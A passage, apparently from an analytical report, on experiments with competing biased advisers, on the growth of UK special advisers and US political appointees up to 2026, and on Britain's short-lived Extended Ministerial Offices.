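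The result changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a hidden problem does twice as much harm as a distorted paper, the adviser in the first row is worth 12 instead of 2. An adviser is therefore more valuable on a bridge that might collapse than on routine grant renewals. The minister also can't easily tell which row applies to her. In the first row, the adviser changes the minister's view of 18 papers and is right about 10 of them, so even a useful adviser is wrong in nearly half of those cases.

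### Rivals in the laboratory

The models assume that everyone calculates well and lies whenever it is to their advantage, but laboratory subjects do neither. Experiments with a single sender have repeatedly found overcommunication, in which senders reveal more than the theory predicts. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts messages such as "high" or "low", but real senders use figures that follow the truth fairly closely. A lone official may therefore be more informative than the flood-barrier example suggests, which leaves less for a rival to add.

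Minozzi and Woon tested competition at the University of Pittsburgh, in six sessions of 15 to 18 people, mostly undergraduates. Each group had two senders and one receiver. In every round, the computer drew a target between −100 and 100 and showed it only to the senders. The receiver earned more the closer her choice came to the target. One sender wanted a choice up to 50 points below the target and the other wanted one up to 50 points above it, and neither knew the exact size of the other's bias. They sent their messages at the same time. Sessions lasted 24 or 32 rounds, and the computer put everyone into new, anonymous groups after each round.

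Senders exaggerated more as the game went on. Only 10 of the 66 made their smallest exaggeration after their largest one. Receivers mostly chose a figure close to the average of the two messages, which works well only if the senders exaggerate equally. For example, if the target is 20 and the messages are −20 and 60, the average is right. If they are −90 and 80, the average is −5, a miss of 25. As the messages moved further apart, the average became a less reliable estimate of the target, and Minozzi and Woon infer that receivers became worse off over time.

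In two of the six sessions, Minozzi and Woon called the senders "lobbyists" and the receiver "the Legislator", and told players that lobbyists might not always want to tell the truth. At first, senders in these sessions gave their own interests more weight than senders in the neutrally worded sessions did, after allowing for how much each sender's opponents had exaggerated before. The difference had disappeared by the last round because people in the neutrally worded sessions had also learned to exaggerate. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition crowds out people's reluctance to lie.

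In a follow-up study, Minozzi and Woon (2016) also found that exaggeration increased until communication broke down. The senders knew they had to exaggerate, but they responded less than they should have to their own interests and to their opponents' earlier behavior.

Players were constantly reshuffled, which probably made this result worse than it would be in a department. A player who exaggerated wildly in one round met strangers in the next, whereas a special adviser who does so must keep working with the same minister, who can remember who was right about the last hospital. But ministers move on quickly, and many policies show results only after the minister, the adviser and the official have all changed jobs.

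An experiment must compare two advisers with one to show whether the second is worth having. Minozzi and Woon (2019) did this in a game where the advisers spoke in turn, varying the size of the advisers' biases and whether they pointed the same way. Receivers did no better with a second adviser in any version. This contradicts Krishna and Morgan's prediction that an adviser with an opposing bias always helps, but it doesn't show that the second adviser did harm. Receivers had learned to discount a lone adviser's exaggeration and already got more information from one adviser than the theory predicted.

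In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari changed another feature by requiring two equally informed senders with conflicting interests to pay if they misreported the facts. The decision-maker again learned no more from two senders than from one. The senders ended up worse off, because they spent more on misreporting than they gained from persuasion. Officials and advisers similarly lose time when they rewrite each other's briefings, while taxpayers fund both salaries.

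*Trust me* (2022), an experiment with buyers and sellers, reports that both groups earned less when sellers competed. Sellers with low-quality products lied more when they had a rival, including those who otherwise found lying hard, and buyers still treated the messages as informative. The sellers were competing to be chosen rather than defending opposite causes. Two special advisers who compete for a minister's favor are in much the same position, and each may promise that the policy will work because the other has promised it.

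### Comparing two reports

Most real decisions involve more than one question, and models of such decisions give more encouraging results. Suppose an official agrees with the minister about how much to spend on a new benefit but wants to introduce it later than she does. Her adviser agrees with her about the date but wants to spend more. She can follow the official on money and the adviser on timing. Neither has a reason to mislead her on the subject where she follows their advice, so she learns the truth about both subjects.

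The economist Marco Battaglini proved in 2002 that even if both advisers are biased on both questions, a decision-maker who knows their biases can usually work out the truth by comparing what they say. She has to use their disagreement about money to correct what they tell her about timing, and vice versa.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people can do this, using 249 students at New York University. The computer picked one of 360 positions on each of two circles, giving 129,600 possible combinations. Two senders saw both points and recommended a position on each circle to a receiver, who could also see how the senders' favorite points differed from her own. She earned $20 for hitting both points exactly and lost $8 for every 45 degrees she was off, down to a minimum of $5. Each student played five rounds in each of the three roles and then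 five more as a receiver.

The three main versions of the game are almost identical mathematically. They differ in how the senders' biases fall across the two circles. Vespa and Wilson measured success on a scale where 0 per cent means doing only as well as if the senders were ignored and 100 per cent means finding the exact truth.

| Bias of one sender (circle 1, circle 2) | Bias of the other sender (circle 1, circle 2) | Success in the last five rounds |
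| --- | --- | --- |
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

In the first version, each sender was unbiased on one circle, as in the benefit example, and receivers chose the exact truth 58 times out of 240. In the other two versions combined, they did so once in 665 attempts.

The third version shows what they missed. Suppose the truth is 100 on both circles. One sender exaggerates by 40 in his preferred direction on each circle and recommends 60 and 140. The other exaggerates by 60 and recommends 160 and 160. The averages are 110 and 150, both wrong. But the senders pull in opposite directions on the first circle, so their recommendations there differ by the sum of their exaggerations, 100. Half of that, 50, is the average exaggeration. Both senders push upward on the second circle, so subtracting 50 from the average there gives 100. Their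 recommendations on the second circle differ by 20 because one sender exaggerated by 20 more than the other. Subtracting half of that difference from the average on the first circle also gives 100.

Hardly anyone reasoned like this. Vespa and Wilson estimated how much weight receivers gave to disagreement on one circle when choosing on the other. In the third version the weight should have been −0.5, but the estimates were 0.02 and −0.05. Receivers treated the circles as separate problems. On each, they averaged the recommendations when the senders disagreed about direction, and subtracted a fixed amount when both leaned the same way. Irregular behavior by the senders explains at most half of the loss, and giving receivers 15 practice rounds at the end instead of five made no substantial difference.

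The failure is discouraging because these receivers had advantages that no minister has. They knew both senders' biases exactly, both senders knew the truth, and they saw the right answer after every early round. Still, a score of 39 per cent means they learned something. Vespa and Wilson also didn't test a version with a single sender, so they could measure how far people fall short of what two advisers could offer, but not whether one adviser would have been better.

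Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, report more encouraging evidence from a much simpler game, in which each of two questions has only two possible answers. They confirm that a receiver can get more information from two senders than theory predicts for a single sender, though how much depends partly on whether each sender shares the receiver's interests on one of the questions.

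Vespa and Wilson suggest framing the debate so that each expert addresses the issue on which their interests match the decision-maker's. A minister could ask the official in the earlier example for a separate paper on costs and the adviser for one on timing. If she asks both for an overall recommendation, she has to separate the two questions herself. Students given a calculator and a list of biases could not do this.

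### When a second adviser should help

The two advisers need opposed biases, but not extreme ones. Krishna and Morgan's theoretical argument for opposition is strong, but the 2019 experiment found no benefit from it. In the legislative committee experiments reported in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, more extreme biases reduced the information that got through, which supports a limit on how far apart the advisers should be. A minister who already suspects that her officials want to spend too much gains most from an adviser who wants to spend somewhat less than she does. An adviser who calls every program a waste would help her little, because she would hear the same thing whatever the facts were.

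The adviser also needs independent information. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because in most of them both senders knew the truth from the start. The case for independence rests on Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning about effort and on the arithmetic of the invented submissions, where an adviser who shared the officials' sources turned a gain of 2 into a loss of 6. However, an adviser who uses independent sources may pick up their biases. For example, one who learns about hospitals from a doctors' union gets facts the department lacks, but may also adopt the union's bias.

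Finally, the minister has to hear both sides directly. If an adviser summarizes the officials' case for her, Sobel and Crawford's model with a single sender applies again, with the adviser's bias in place of the official's. Officials' accounts of gatekeeping suggest that this happens. Even if she reads both sides' papers, she may combine them badly, as Vespa and Wilson's receivers did, and the reading takes up the time she hired the adviser to save. She can reduce the burden by hearing both sides only on the decisions where a hidden mistake would do the most harm, provided that someone other than the adviser helps her choose them.

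## Official records: how many advisers and appointees there are

Economists usually model a leader with one or two advisers. On 31 March 2026 British ministers had 159 special advisers between them, and by the end of July the US president had 2,928 appointees of the two main kinds that need no Senate vote. Both figures are the highest in decades of records. British numbers have been rising for about thirty years, while American numbers changed little between the early 1990s and 2025.

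### The British count

Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister, began to appoint political supporters in significant numbers in 1964. He wanted them to guard the party's manifesto against a civil service that Labour thought conservative by temperament. He set up a more regular system when he returned to office in 1974. It is hard to say how quickly the practice spread, because Martin Stanley, a former civil servant who compiles *Special Advisers - Statistics*, knows of no comparable figures from before 1994.

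The later growth is easier to follow. Dunton's *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer* (2026) gives ranges for the 1990s and 2000s ("spad" is Whitehall shorthand for special adviser). The Institute for Government's *Five things we learnt from 14 years of Conservative special advisers* covers 2010 to 2024. The most recent figures come from the government's yearly reports to Parliament, including the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2025* (2025).

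| Date | Prime minister | Special advisers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990s | Major | 34 to 38 | Dunton |
| 1997–2007 | Blair | 70 to 84 | Dunton |
| 2007–2010 | Brown | 73 to 74 | Dunton |
| June 2010 | Cameron | 63 | Institute for Government |
| Late 2020 | Johnson | 114 | Stanley |
| March 2024 | Sunak | 128 | Institute for Government |
| 31 March 2025 | Starmer | 130 | Cabinet Office |
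| 31 March 2026 | Starmer | 159 | Cabinet Office |

The increases had different causes. Under Blair, numbers rose in the prime minister's office and in the departments, most of all in the Council of Economic Advisers that Gordon Brown set up as chancellor. Stanley attributes the growth after 2010 mainly to the Liberal Democrats, the junior party in Cameron's coalition, who had their own advisers. The party presumably needed them as much to deal with the Conservatives as with officials, so this part of the growth is weak evidence that ministers distrusted the civil service.

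Prime ministers have tried to hold the number down and failed. Cameron and his deputy, Nick Clegg, agreed in 2010 to set a limit, but within two years they had more advisers than Blair ever did. The ministerial code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, allowed each cabinet minister two advisers. By 2021 most had three, and three secretaries of state had four or five. Starmer dropped the limit of two in 2024. In May 2026 Danny Kruger, policy chief of the right-wing party Reform UK, said it would appoint significantly more advisers if it won the next election.

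The number of advisers dipped between March 2024 and March 2025, although the figures for those two months are almost the same. McAlary and Savur, in *What we know about the Labour government’s special advisers*, used departments' records of advisers' gifts and meetings to count 116 in the last three months of 2024. Part of the later growth was therefore a new government filling its posts, and the 22 per cent rise in the year to March 2026 was less sudden than the March figures make it look.

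Excluding severance, the pay bill fell from £14.1 million in 2023–24 to £13.6 million in 2024–25, then rose 30 per cent to £17.7 million in 2025–26. The total bill, including severance, was £14.4 million, £16.7 million and £17.9 million in those years. It rose only 7 per cent in the last year because the 2024–25 figure includes £3.1 million in severance pay, mostly for Conservative advisers who lost their jobs at the 2024 election.

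### How many work for the prime minister

Much of the growth since 2010 has been at the centre of government, which the Institute for Government defines as No 10, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The number of advisers there peaked at 63 in 2020. In seven of the 14 years from 2010 to 2024, the centre had more advisers than all the other departments together. The institute says this is because No 10 does more political work than a department and has fewer officials to support it.

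The most recent increase was spread more widely among ministers. The Cabinet Office's list of names has 54 advisers under the prime minister in March 2026, up from 42 a year earlier. Those 12 posts were among 29 added overall, and the prime minister's share of all advisers rose only from 32 to 34 per cent. The transport secretary went from two advisers to five and the health secretary from five to seven, while the chancellor went from nine to eight.

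Where an adviser works affects who gains from the advice. The transport secretary's three extra advisers can read transport papers. Another adviser in No 10 gives the prime minister a second view of what departments propose. This may strengthen him against the transport secretary as well as transport officials.

### Powers that changed without the numbers

The Civil Service (Amendment) Order in Council 1997 allowed up to three special advisers to manage permanent officials, the biggest formal power that advisers have held since the 1990s. Only two had this authority at first, and later only one. Gordon Brown revoked it in 2007, and none of the 159 advisers in post in 2026 could legally manage permanent officials.

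Changes to the advisers' code of conduct expanded their other powers. In 2003 the government proposed letting advisers pass on ministers' instructions to officials. Critics feared that advisers would come between ministers and the civil service, and the government settled for letting them commission work from officials. Advisers had previously only given advice, but in 2005 the government revised the code so that they could ask officials for internal analyses and assist ministers with any departmental business.

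The Conservative government added "instructions" to the code in 2015 without consulting anyone. Ministers said the change only recognised existing practice. If they were right, advisers had gained this influence earlier, with no change in the rules. Either way, a graph of adviser numbers would not show the gain in influence.

### A new office for the prime minister

The government published the record figure of 159 on 16 July 2026. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister within a week. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* (2026) gives 21 July as Burnham's first full day in office. Starmer's 54 advisers lost their posts when he left office, though Burnham could reappoint them.

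On that first full day, Burnham's government announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. According to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the office combines No 10, a new No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet. No 10 North takes over policy on local economic growth from the Treasury, and strategy on growth and devolution from the housing and local government department.

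The new Office for the PM and Cabinet is a form of centralization, but a permanent official will run it. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reports that its head will be Romeo, who as cabinet secretary is the country's most senior civil servant. A minister, Louise Haigh, is expected to provide political leadership. Nixon, by contrast, staffed his counter-bureaucracy in the White House with people he had chosen himself.

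The Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government recommended such an office in 2024. If the institute is right that prime ministers hire so many advisers partly because No 10 lacks officials, Burnham should be able to manage with fewer than 54. The March 2027 count will be a first test of this.

### American numbers were flat until 2025

US presidents can make more than 4,000 political appointments, including to Senate-confirmed positions and seats on boards and commissions. The best long-term data cover two groups that need no Senate vote, Schedule C appointees and appointed members of the Senior Executive Service. These data appear in *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, by the Partnership for Public Service. The partnership is a nonprofit that wants fewer political appointees, but its data come from the records of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the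 government's personnel agency.

| President | Highest number of Schedule C appointees | Highest number of appointed Senior Executive Service members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reagan | 1,501 | 586 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1,783 | 733 |
| Clinton | 1,760 | 778 |
| George W. Bush | 1,690 | 691 |
| Obama | 1,540 | 748 |
| Trump, first term | 1,642 | 759 |
| Biden | 1,686 | 774 |
| Trump, second term, to January 2026 | 1,835 | 770 |

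Moe expected presidents of both parties to politicize, and the similar peaks under Republicans and Democrats fit that. He might have been more surprised that neither column has a clear upward trend from the first President Bush to Biden. Congress limits appointees to 10 per cent of Senior Executive Service positions, which may explain the lack of growth in the second column. But it sets no limit on Schedule C, so presidents could have appointed more people and did not. They may have had as many as they could use or recruit.

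Trump broke the pattern in his second term, with 2,571 appointees of the two kinds after one year, compared with 1,793 for Biden and 1,533 in his own first term. By 31 July 2026 he had 2,928, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. The previous record was 2,531, under Clinton.

Over the same period, resignations, retirements and dismissals reduced the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service from 8,127 at the end of Biden's term to 5,837 in January 2026. Appointees' share of the filled posts rose to 11.7 per cent. Most of that rise came from the departures. If the number of career members had not fallen, the same 770 appointees would have held less than 9 per cent of the filled posts. The share can exceed the legal limit of 10 per cent because the limit applies to all the positions allocated to agencies, including vacant ones.

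Appointees have also been leaving quickly. In the first 18 months, 934 left the government, more than twice as many as under Obama or Biden, partly because there were more of them to begin with. The departure rate of 24.6 per cent was lower than the 28.3 per cent in Trump's first term, but nearly half of those who left had served less than a year. About 70 per cent of the people whom recent presidents appointed in their first 18 months had never worked in the federal government before, so those who leave within a year have little time to learn what the career staff know, let alone to check it.

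### Making career officials easier to dismiss

In January 2025, just after returning to office, Trump issued an executive order creating Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career jobs with influence over policy whose holders lose their protection against dismissal. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, describes it as a revival of Schedule F, a similar plan from Trump's first term, and reports an original estimate that it would cover about 50,000 employees.

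OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) then set out the detailed rule on 6 February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. Agencies must still fill these jobs without regard to party, and the people in them remain career officials. But an agency can now dismiss them at will, without the usual procedures, and they cannot appeal to an independent body.

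On 3 June 2026 Trump signed the order that named the jobs. It moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, since several people can hold the same position. The administration says 97 per cent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale. Bednar compiled the job titles in the order's 229-page appendix and found mostly managers, plus budget and policy analysts, lawyers and personnel specialists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put epidemiologists and physicians on its list.

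The share of jobs listed varies greatly between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. Moe thought presidents were bound to sacrifice the budget office's neutral competence, and its career analysts now have some of the least secure jobs in the civil service.

The administration has also created Schedule G, a class of political appointees that, like Schedule C, has no legal limit on numbers. The Partnership for Public Service does not include Schedule G appointees in its totals.

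Schedule G adds appointees who are loyal to the president, whereas Schedule Policy/Career makes existing career officials easier to dismiss without adding anyone. If a president doubts a career economist's forecast of what a tariff will cost, an appointee who knows the subject can give him a second opinion. Making the economist easier to dismiss doesn't give him one, and it may make her forecast less honest, because she would risk her job by telling him that the tariff will raise prices.

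Schedule Policy/Career may still give the president more control. An official who has been delaying a policy has good reason to stop if her agency can dismiss her next week. In the long run, though, it makes officials' jobs less secure, which in Gailmard and Patty's model gives them less reason to become experts.

### The arguments over the new schedule

In making the government's case, OPM argues that presidents must execute hundreds of thousands of separate statutory provisions and can do so only through thousands of career officials whose work they cannot check. If those officials are nearly impossible to remove, it says, voters can change the president without changing what the government does. OPM adds that supervisors report great difficulty dismissing people for poor work or misconduct. Its director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the June order was "very much about accountability",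 according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

OPM also makes a historical argument that its critics tend to underrate. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required competitive examinations for hiring but deliberately left officials easy to dismiss. Its drafters thought politicians would have little reason to fire people if they couldn't give the vacant jobs to campaign workers. Congress required written reasons for dismissal in 1912, but employees had no right of appeal until 1944, when veterans gained one. A merit system can therefore exist without strong job protection, as it did in the United States for about sixty years.

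But that reasoning is about patronage, since competitive hiring removes the incentive to fire a tax inspector and give the job to a donor's relative. It does much less to protect an official whose advice is unwelcome, because a president who wants her gone benefits from her departure whoever replaces her. OPM requires agencies to write internal policies against prohibited personnel practices, such as dismissals for political reasons, so the agency that dismisses an official would also decide whether it broke the rules.

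Critics see the order as a return to the nineteenth-century spoils system. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, argues that it strips career workers of protections against political retaliation, as the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers ‘at-will’ employees* (2026) reports. Of about 40,500 public comments on the proposed rule, 94 per cent were opposed and 5 per cent supportive. These figures reflect how strongly opponents felt rather than public opinion, because people chose whether to comment and some wrote for large organizations.

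It is uncertain why the order covered only 8,000 people. Bednar thinks the administration began with senior managers because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add other groups if it wins. He points to the gap between that number and the earlier estimate, and to the breadth of the February rule. This evidence makes further transfers likely, but agencies may simply have identified fewer suitable jobs than the White House had expected.

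### The lawsuits

By early June 2026, three employee and whistleblower groups and the National Treasury Employees Union had sued over Schedule Policy/Career. Most of the cases had been on hold until the administration moved jobs into the schedule, and Bednar expected them to resume after the order.

In the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, Congress denied the usual protections to people in certain jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule that reserved this description for political appointees. OPM has now withdrawn that reading and applies the phrase to career officials too. The job titles on the list lend support to both readings. A budget analyst who drafts options for the president plausibly advocates policy, but a procurement manager less clearly does.

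The plaintiffs also have a constitutional argument. Officials who already had job protection arguably owned something of value, which the government may not take away without notice and a hearing. Bednar finds this argument serious but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive than the lower courts.

In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled against the administration in a related dispute over firings that it had justified by the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. According to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, Furman rejected the claim that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps presidential power. The ruling helps defenders of civil service protections generally, but it does not decide whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful. The administration bases that schedule on an exemption that Congress wrote into the same Act, and this statutory defense could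 succeed even if the constitutional argument fails.

### What headcounts leave out

The British list gives each adviser's name, minister and pay band, but no job title. Jonathan Powell, the national security adviser, counts the same as a junior adviser in the lowest band. The list doesn't separate people who challenge officials' analysis from people who brief journalists, though the Cabinet Office does mark members of the Council of Economic Advisers with a footnote. There were four in March 2025 and three a year later, when the total number of special advisers reached a record high.

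A yearly snapshot also hides turnover. Of the 42 advisers on the prime minister's list in March 2025, 12 were no longer on it a year later, including five of the ten in the top pay band. Between 2010 and 2014 an average of 73 per cent of advisers stayed in their role for a year, but between 2015 and 2020 only 36 per cent did. Some advisers never appear because the government published no official report on those who served during Liz Truss's short premiership in 2022.

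In the United States, where appointees work can matter more than how many there are. The Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned* describes appointees in budget, technology and procurement offices that career officials have historically run. Government Executive's *Federal oversight faces 'structural conflict' as political appointees enter IG offices* (2026) reports that sixteen agencies, including the tax service and the Forest Service, now have appointees without Senate confirmation for the first time in 15 years. One appointee in the office of an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, could do more to change what a president learns about that agency than ten in its press office. Lewis argues that some Schedule C jobs are rewards for supporters, and these may add nothing to the president's control.

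Governments can also appoint advisers under other titles. On 2 February 2026 Starmer "directly appointed" a corporate finance adviser and an energy specialist to his No 10 team, according to the press release *Appointment of Victoria Buhler as the Prime Minister’s Deputy Adviser on Business* (2026). Neither is on the list of special advisers for 31 March. They may have left within two months, but more likely they held another kind of post. Burnham's team has continued the practice by appointing a former BBC executive as an "expert adviser" on structure and process, according to Civil Service World's *No.10 appoints ‘expert adviser on structure and process’* (2026). Labour's use of exceptions to the merit rules in 2024 had a similar effect, and the Institute for Government suspects that the aim was to keep the official number of special advisers below Sunak's.

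The labels for American officials are also becoming less informative. The 8,000 people Trump reclassified in June still count as career officials, although their agencies can now dismiss them almost as easily as Schedule C appointees.

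## The Extended Ministerial Offices, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 Britain's coalition government let ministers in charge of departments set up Extended Ministerial Offices as a counterweight to permanent officials. Each office could combine the minister's private office with special advisers and outside experts. No minister opened one before the 2015 election. Five departments then opened one or began to set one up, and Theresa May's government abolished the offices in December 2016.

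### Why the government thought ministers needed more help

Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, asked the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, to study how other countries hold civil servants to account. IPPR was the first organisation to advise ministers through the Contestable Policy Fund, which paid for policy advice from outside the civil service. The Cabinet Office chose New Zealand, Australia, Singapore, Sweden, France, the United States and the European Union for comparison, and IPPR added Canada.

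IPPR's *Accountability and Responsiveness in the Senior Civil Service*, published in June 2013, argued that British ministers had too little support. A private office had six to twelve officials, usually only one of them senior, and ministers lost time to urgent problems and departmental routine. Special advisers were often young and did not know how to get things done in Whitehall. Ministers also complained that officials had a monopoly on advice. Nick Herbert, a former policing minister, said an official had told him he couldn't seek advice outside Whitehall because "We don't want people marking our work."

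IPPR's figures show how few political staff Britain had, but the World Bank ratings it also printed make clear that those figures are not evidence that having more improves government.

| Country | Ministers' staff, as IPPR counted them | World Bank percentile for government effectiveness, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 82 special advisers | 92.4 |
| New Zealand | 58 political staff | 98.1 |
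| Australia | Over 400 political staff | 95.3 |
| Canada | About 600 political staff | 97.2 |
| France | Over 500 members of ministers' personal staffs | 88.2 |

Australia and Canada ranked above Britain, but France ranked below it. The French figure includes career civil servants, who made up 70 to 80 per cent of ministers' personal staff, whereas the British figure excludes the officials in private offices. A British cabinet minister with twelve officials and two special advisers had a staff of 14, close to the French government's limit of 15 for a senior minister, though French ministers often exceeded that limit. The clearer difference was that French ministers chose their whole staff and got more experienced people.

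IPPR recommended that ministers personally appoint everyone in a larger office, including officials, outside experts and perhaps half a dozen special advisers. Experience abroad led it to reject an office made up only of political staff. In France, officials by then rarely dealt with ministers directly, and two members of parliament had complained of a "parallel administration". Australian ministers had their offices in the parliament building, away from their departments. IPPR wanted enough permanent officials in the British offices to keep ministers in touch with their departments.

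The Institute for Government had made a more cautious proposal in March for extra advisers appointed jointly by the minister and the permanent secretary, the official who runs the department (Civil Service World, 2013). Paun suggested in *Boost private offices says Akash Paun* that the minister choose from a panel's shortlist.

Both proposals relied heavily on the opinions of people in government. The Institute for Government's *Supporting Ministers to Lead* (2013) drew mainly on a seminar and about a dozen interviews. The political scientists Richards and Smith criticised IPPR for not really reviewing the evidence, and argued that its plan to give politicians more say over senior appointments would undermine the civil service's independence. They were right that the evidence was thin. IPPR had shown that ministers felt they had too little help and had fewer political staff than ministers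 elsewhere, but not that more staff would improve their decisions.

### Setting up an office

The government published its guidance on extended ministerial offices on 27 November 2013. In July 2015 it removed the clauses about coalition government, according to the update history on the Cabinet Office's *Extended ministerial offices* (2013) page.

A minister who wanted an extended office first had to consult the permanent secretary about its staff, skills and budget. The prime minister then had to approve the plan before the minister promised anyone a job. Under the Cabinet Office's original guidance, the prime minister made this decision with the deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, so a Conservative minister needed the agreement of another party's leader.

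Special advisers in the office remained subject to their existing rules, but a minister could make one of them chief of staff, with day-to-day responsibility for the others. The outside appointees became temporary civil servants, who had to be politically impartial.

Permanent secretaries normally manage a department's staff on the minister's behalf. In an Extended Ministerial Office, the minister could keep that power or give it to the principal private secretary, the official who runs the private office. Ministers also had to contribute to staff appraisals. When the minister left, the successor decided whether to have such an office and needed fresh approval from the prime minister. Permanent officials would return to the department, while outsiders would normally leave the civil service.

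Each office also had to include someone who checked that the government's main policies were being carried out. Under both the original and the revised Cabinet Office guidance, that person reported to the head of the minister's office and to the head of the Cabinet Office's Implementation Unit. A minister who wanted help dealing with officials therefore had to accept a member of staff who kept the centre of government informed about the department.

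### The rule that advice must arrive unaltered

To prevent gatekeeping, the guidance required that "Advice from officials in the Department must go to the Minister unaltered". The minister's staff could still comment on it. Suppose officials warn that a flood scheme will cost £80 million more than the minister has announced, and an expert in her office thinks their estimate is too high. He can attach a note explaining why, but he can't remove the warning or replace their figure with his own. The minister can then compare the two arguments, which she couldn't do if he gave her only a summary.

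The rule also protected officials by letting them put their concerns on record for someone to discover later, as Prospect's *World of statecraft* (2013) pointed out. If the flood scheme overspent, the minister could not claim that nobody had warned her. Prospect described an implicit deal in which officials keep their disagreements private in return for influence over ministers. If the new offices became a "ring of steel" around ministers, officials would lose that influence and might distance themselves from decisions. Prospect feared this would create two departments in each building.

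But the rule protected only the wording of advice. An office that could make policy itself might not ask the department for advice. Its staff could also hold a paper back until there was little time to read it, or press officials to change a draft before they submitted it. Officials had no right to see the office's comments and answer them. In Krishna and Morgan's model of expert debate, that right of reply makes a rival's objections trustworthy. The Cabinet Office made no one responsible for checking that ministers' offices followed the rule.

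### The Civil Service Commission's conditions

The law requires open competition for civil service jobs unless the Civil Service Commission, the independent body that regulates recruitment, makes an exception. The Commission made one for the new offices in October 2013. Its head, Sir David Normington, had opposed Maude's original plan. The Commission adopted three safeguards: a veto on party activists, fixed terms, and management by an official instead of the minister. Dunton (2016), in *Ministerial Code update scraps Maude's controversial EMOs*, describes them only as Normington's "proposed solutions".

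The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles* (2014) allowed outsiders to serve a single term of up to five years. They had to bring experience or knowledge that the civil service lacked, and do a specific job in support of the minister. They could not move to another civil service job without winning an open competition. The department's accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, had to confirm each year that the job was still necessary and that the person was still acting impartially.

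The veto covered anyone who had worked for the minister, a party colleague or the minister's party in the previous five years. The Commission could still approve a party researcher with real expertise. It also had to approve senior appointments.

The requirement that an official manage each outsider is in some tension with the Cabinet Office's statement that ministers could manage their own staff. The Commission explained in a footnote that it wanted to stop special advisers managing civil servants, and that all civil servants in the office would still work to support the minister. Presumably the minister would set the outsider's work and an official would be the line manager.

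This arrangement could divide an appointee's loyalties. An expert who owed her job to the minister would have to remain impartial even when the minister wanted evidence for a policy and she had found evidence against it. The FDA, the union for senior officials, had been worried about the offices but welcomed the Commission's rules. Brecknell (2013), in *Civil Service Commission publishes Extended Ministerial Office guidance*, reports that the union's general secretary, Dave Penman, said the rules had "resolved quite a number" of its concerns. He added that people might still go beyond the rules, but that clear guidelines made it possible to police such breaches.

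The safeguards also made the new offices harder to use than an existing alternative, the ordinary temporary appointment.

| | Special adviser | Outsider in an Extended Ministerial Office | Ordinary temporary appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime minister's approval | For each adviser | For the office | Not required |
| Political impartiality | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Longest term | Until the minister leaves or just after an election | Five years, not renewable | Two years, or longer if the Commission agrees |
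| Commission's prior approval | Not required | For senior posts and recent party workers | For senior posts |

A department could make a temporary appointment when the need was too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. If the post was not senior, the department could hire a former party researcher for up to two years without asking the prime minister or the Commission. Recent chancellors and foreign secretaries have stayed in office for roughly two years, so few ministers would have needed a longer appointment.

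### Five departments

The Commission planned to assess the offices in autumn 2014, after their first year, but Civil Service World reports that ministers set up none before the coalition ended in May 2015.

In a written answer of 16 March 2016, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Extended Ministerial Offices* (2016), the government listed five departments that had set up offices or were setting them up: the Cabinet Office, the Scotland Office, and the departments for education, for local government, and for environment, food and rural affairs (Defra). The government was also asked which staff the offices had recruited and which came from outside the civil service. It gave no names or numbers, but said it would publish information about the staff much as it did for senior civil servants.

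Of the five offices, Defra's is the only one with much evidence of what it did. Hughes, in *Is scrapping Extended Ministerial Offices a mistake?*, reports that Liz Truss, then environment secretary, appointed a specialist from the Open Data Institute to work on the department's open data programme, and a food campaigner to promote British produce. Truss called herself a "huge fan" of the model. Her permanent secretary, Clare Moriarty, compared the office to "an enriched strategy unit" and said it helped bridge the gap between what ministers think and how officials usually work.

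Moriarty's praise is stronger evidence than Truss's, because the critics' main fear was that the offices would cut ministers off from officials like her. Still, a permanent secretary is unlikely to criticise her minister's office in public. The two appointments also look more like extra help with particular projects than a check on official advice. Neither woman gave a published example of the office preventing a bad decision, though a data specialist may well notice that officials have misjudged what a database can do.

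On 21 December 2016 the government published a new version of the Ministerial Code without the section that allowed the offices. That section had been in the code since October 2015. May did not mention the change in her foreword. In January 2017 the Liberal Democrat leader, Tim Farron, asked how many staff each office had. Ben Gummer, the Cabinet Office minister, gave no figures in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Extended Ministerial Offices*, 2017). He said his officials were working with the Commission and departments to disband any remaining offices. The Commission was still discussing with the government what would happen to their staff.

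### Why so few ministers wanted one

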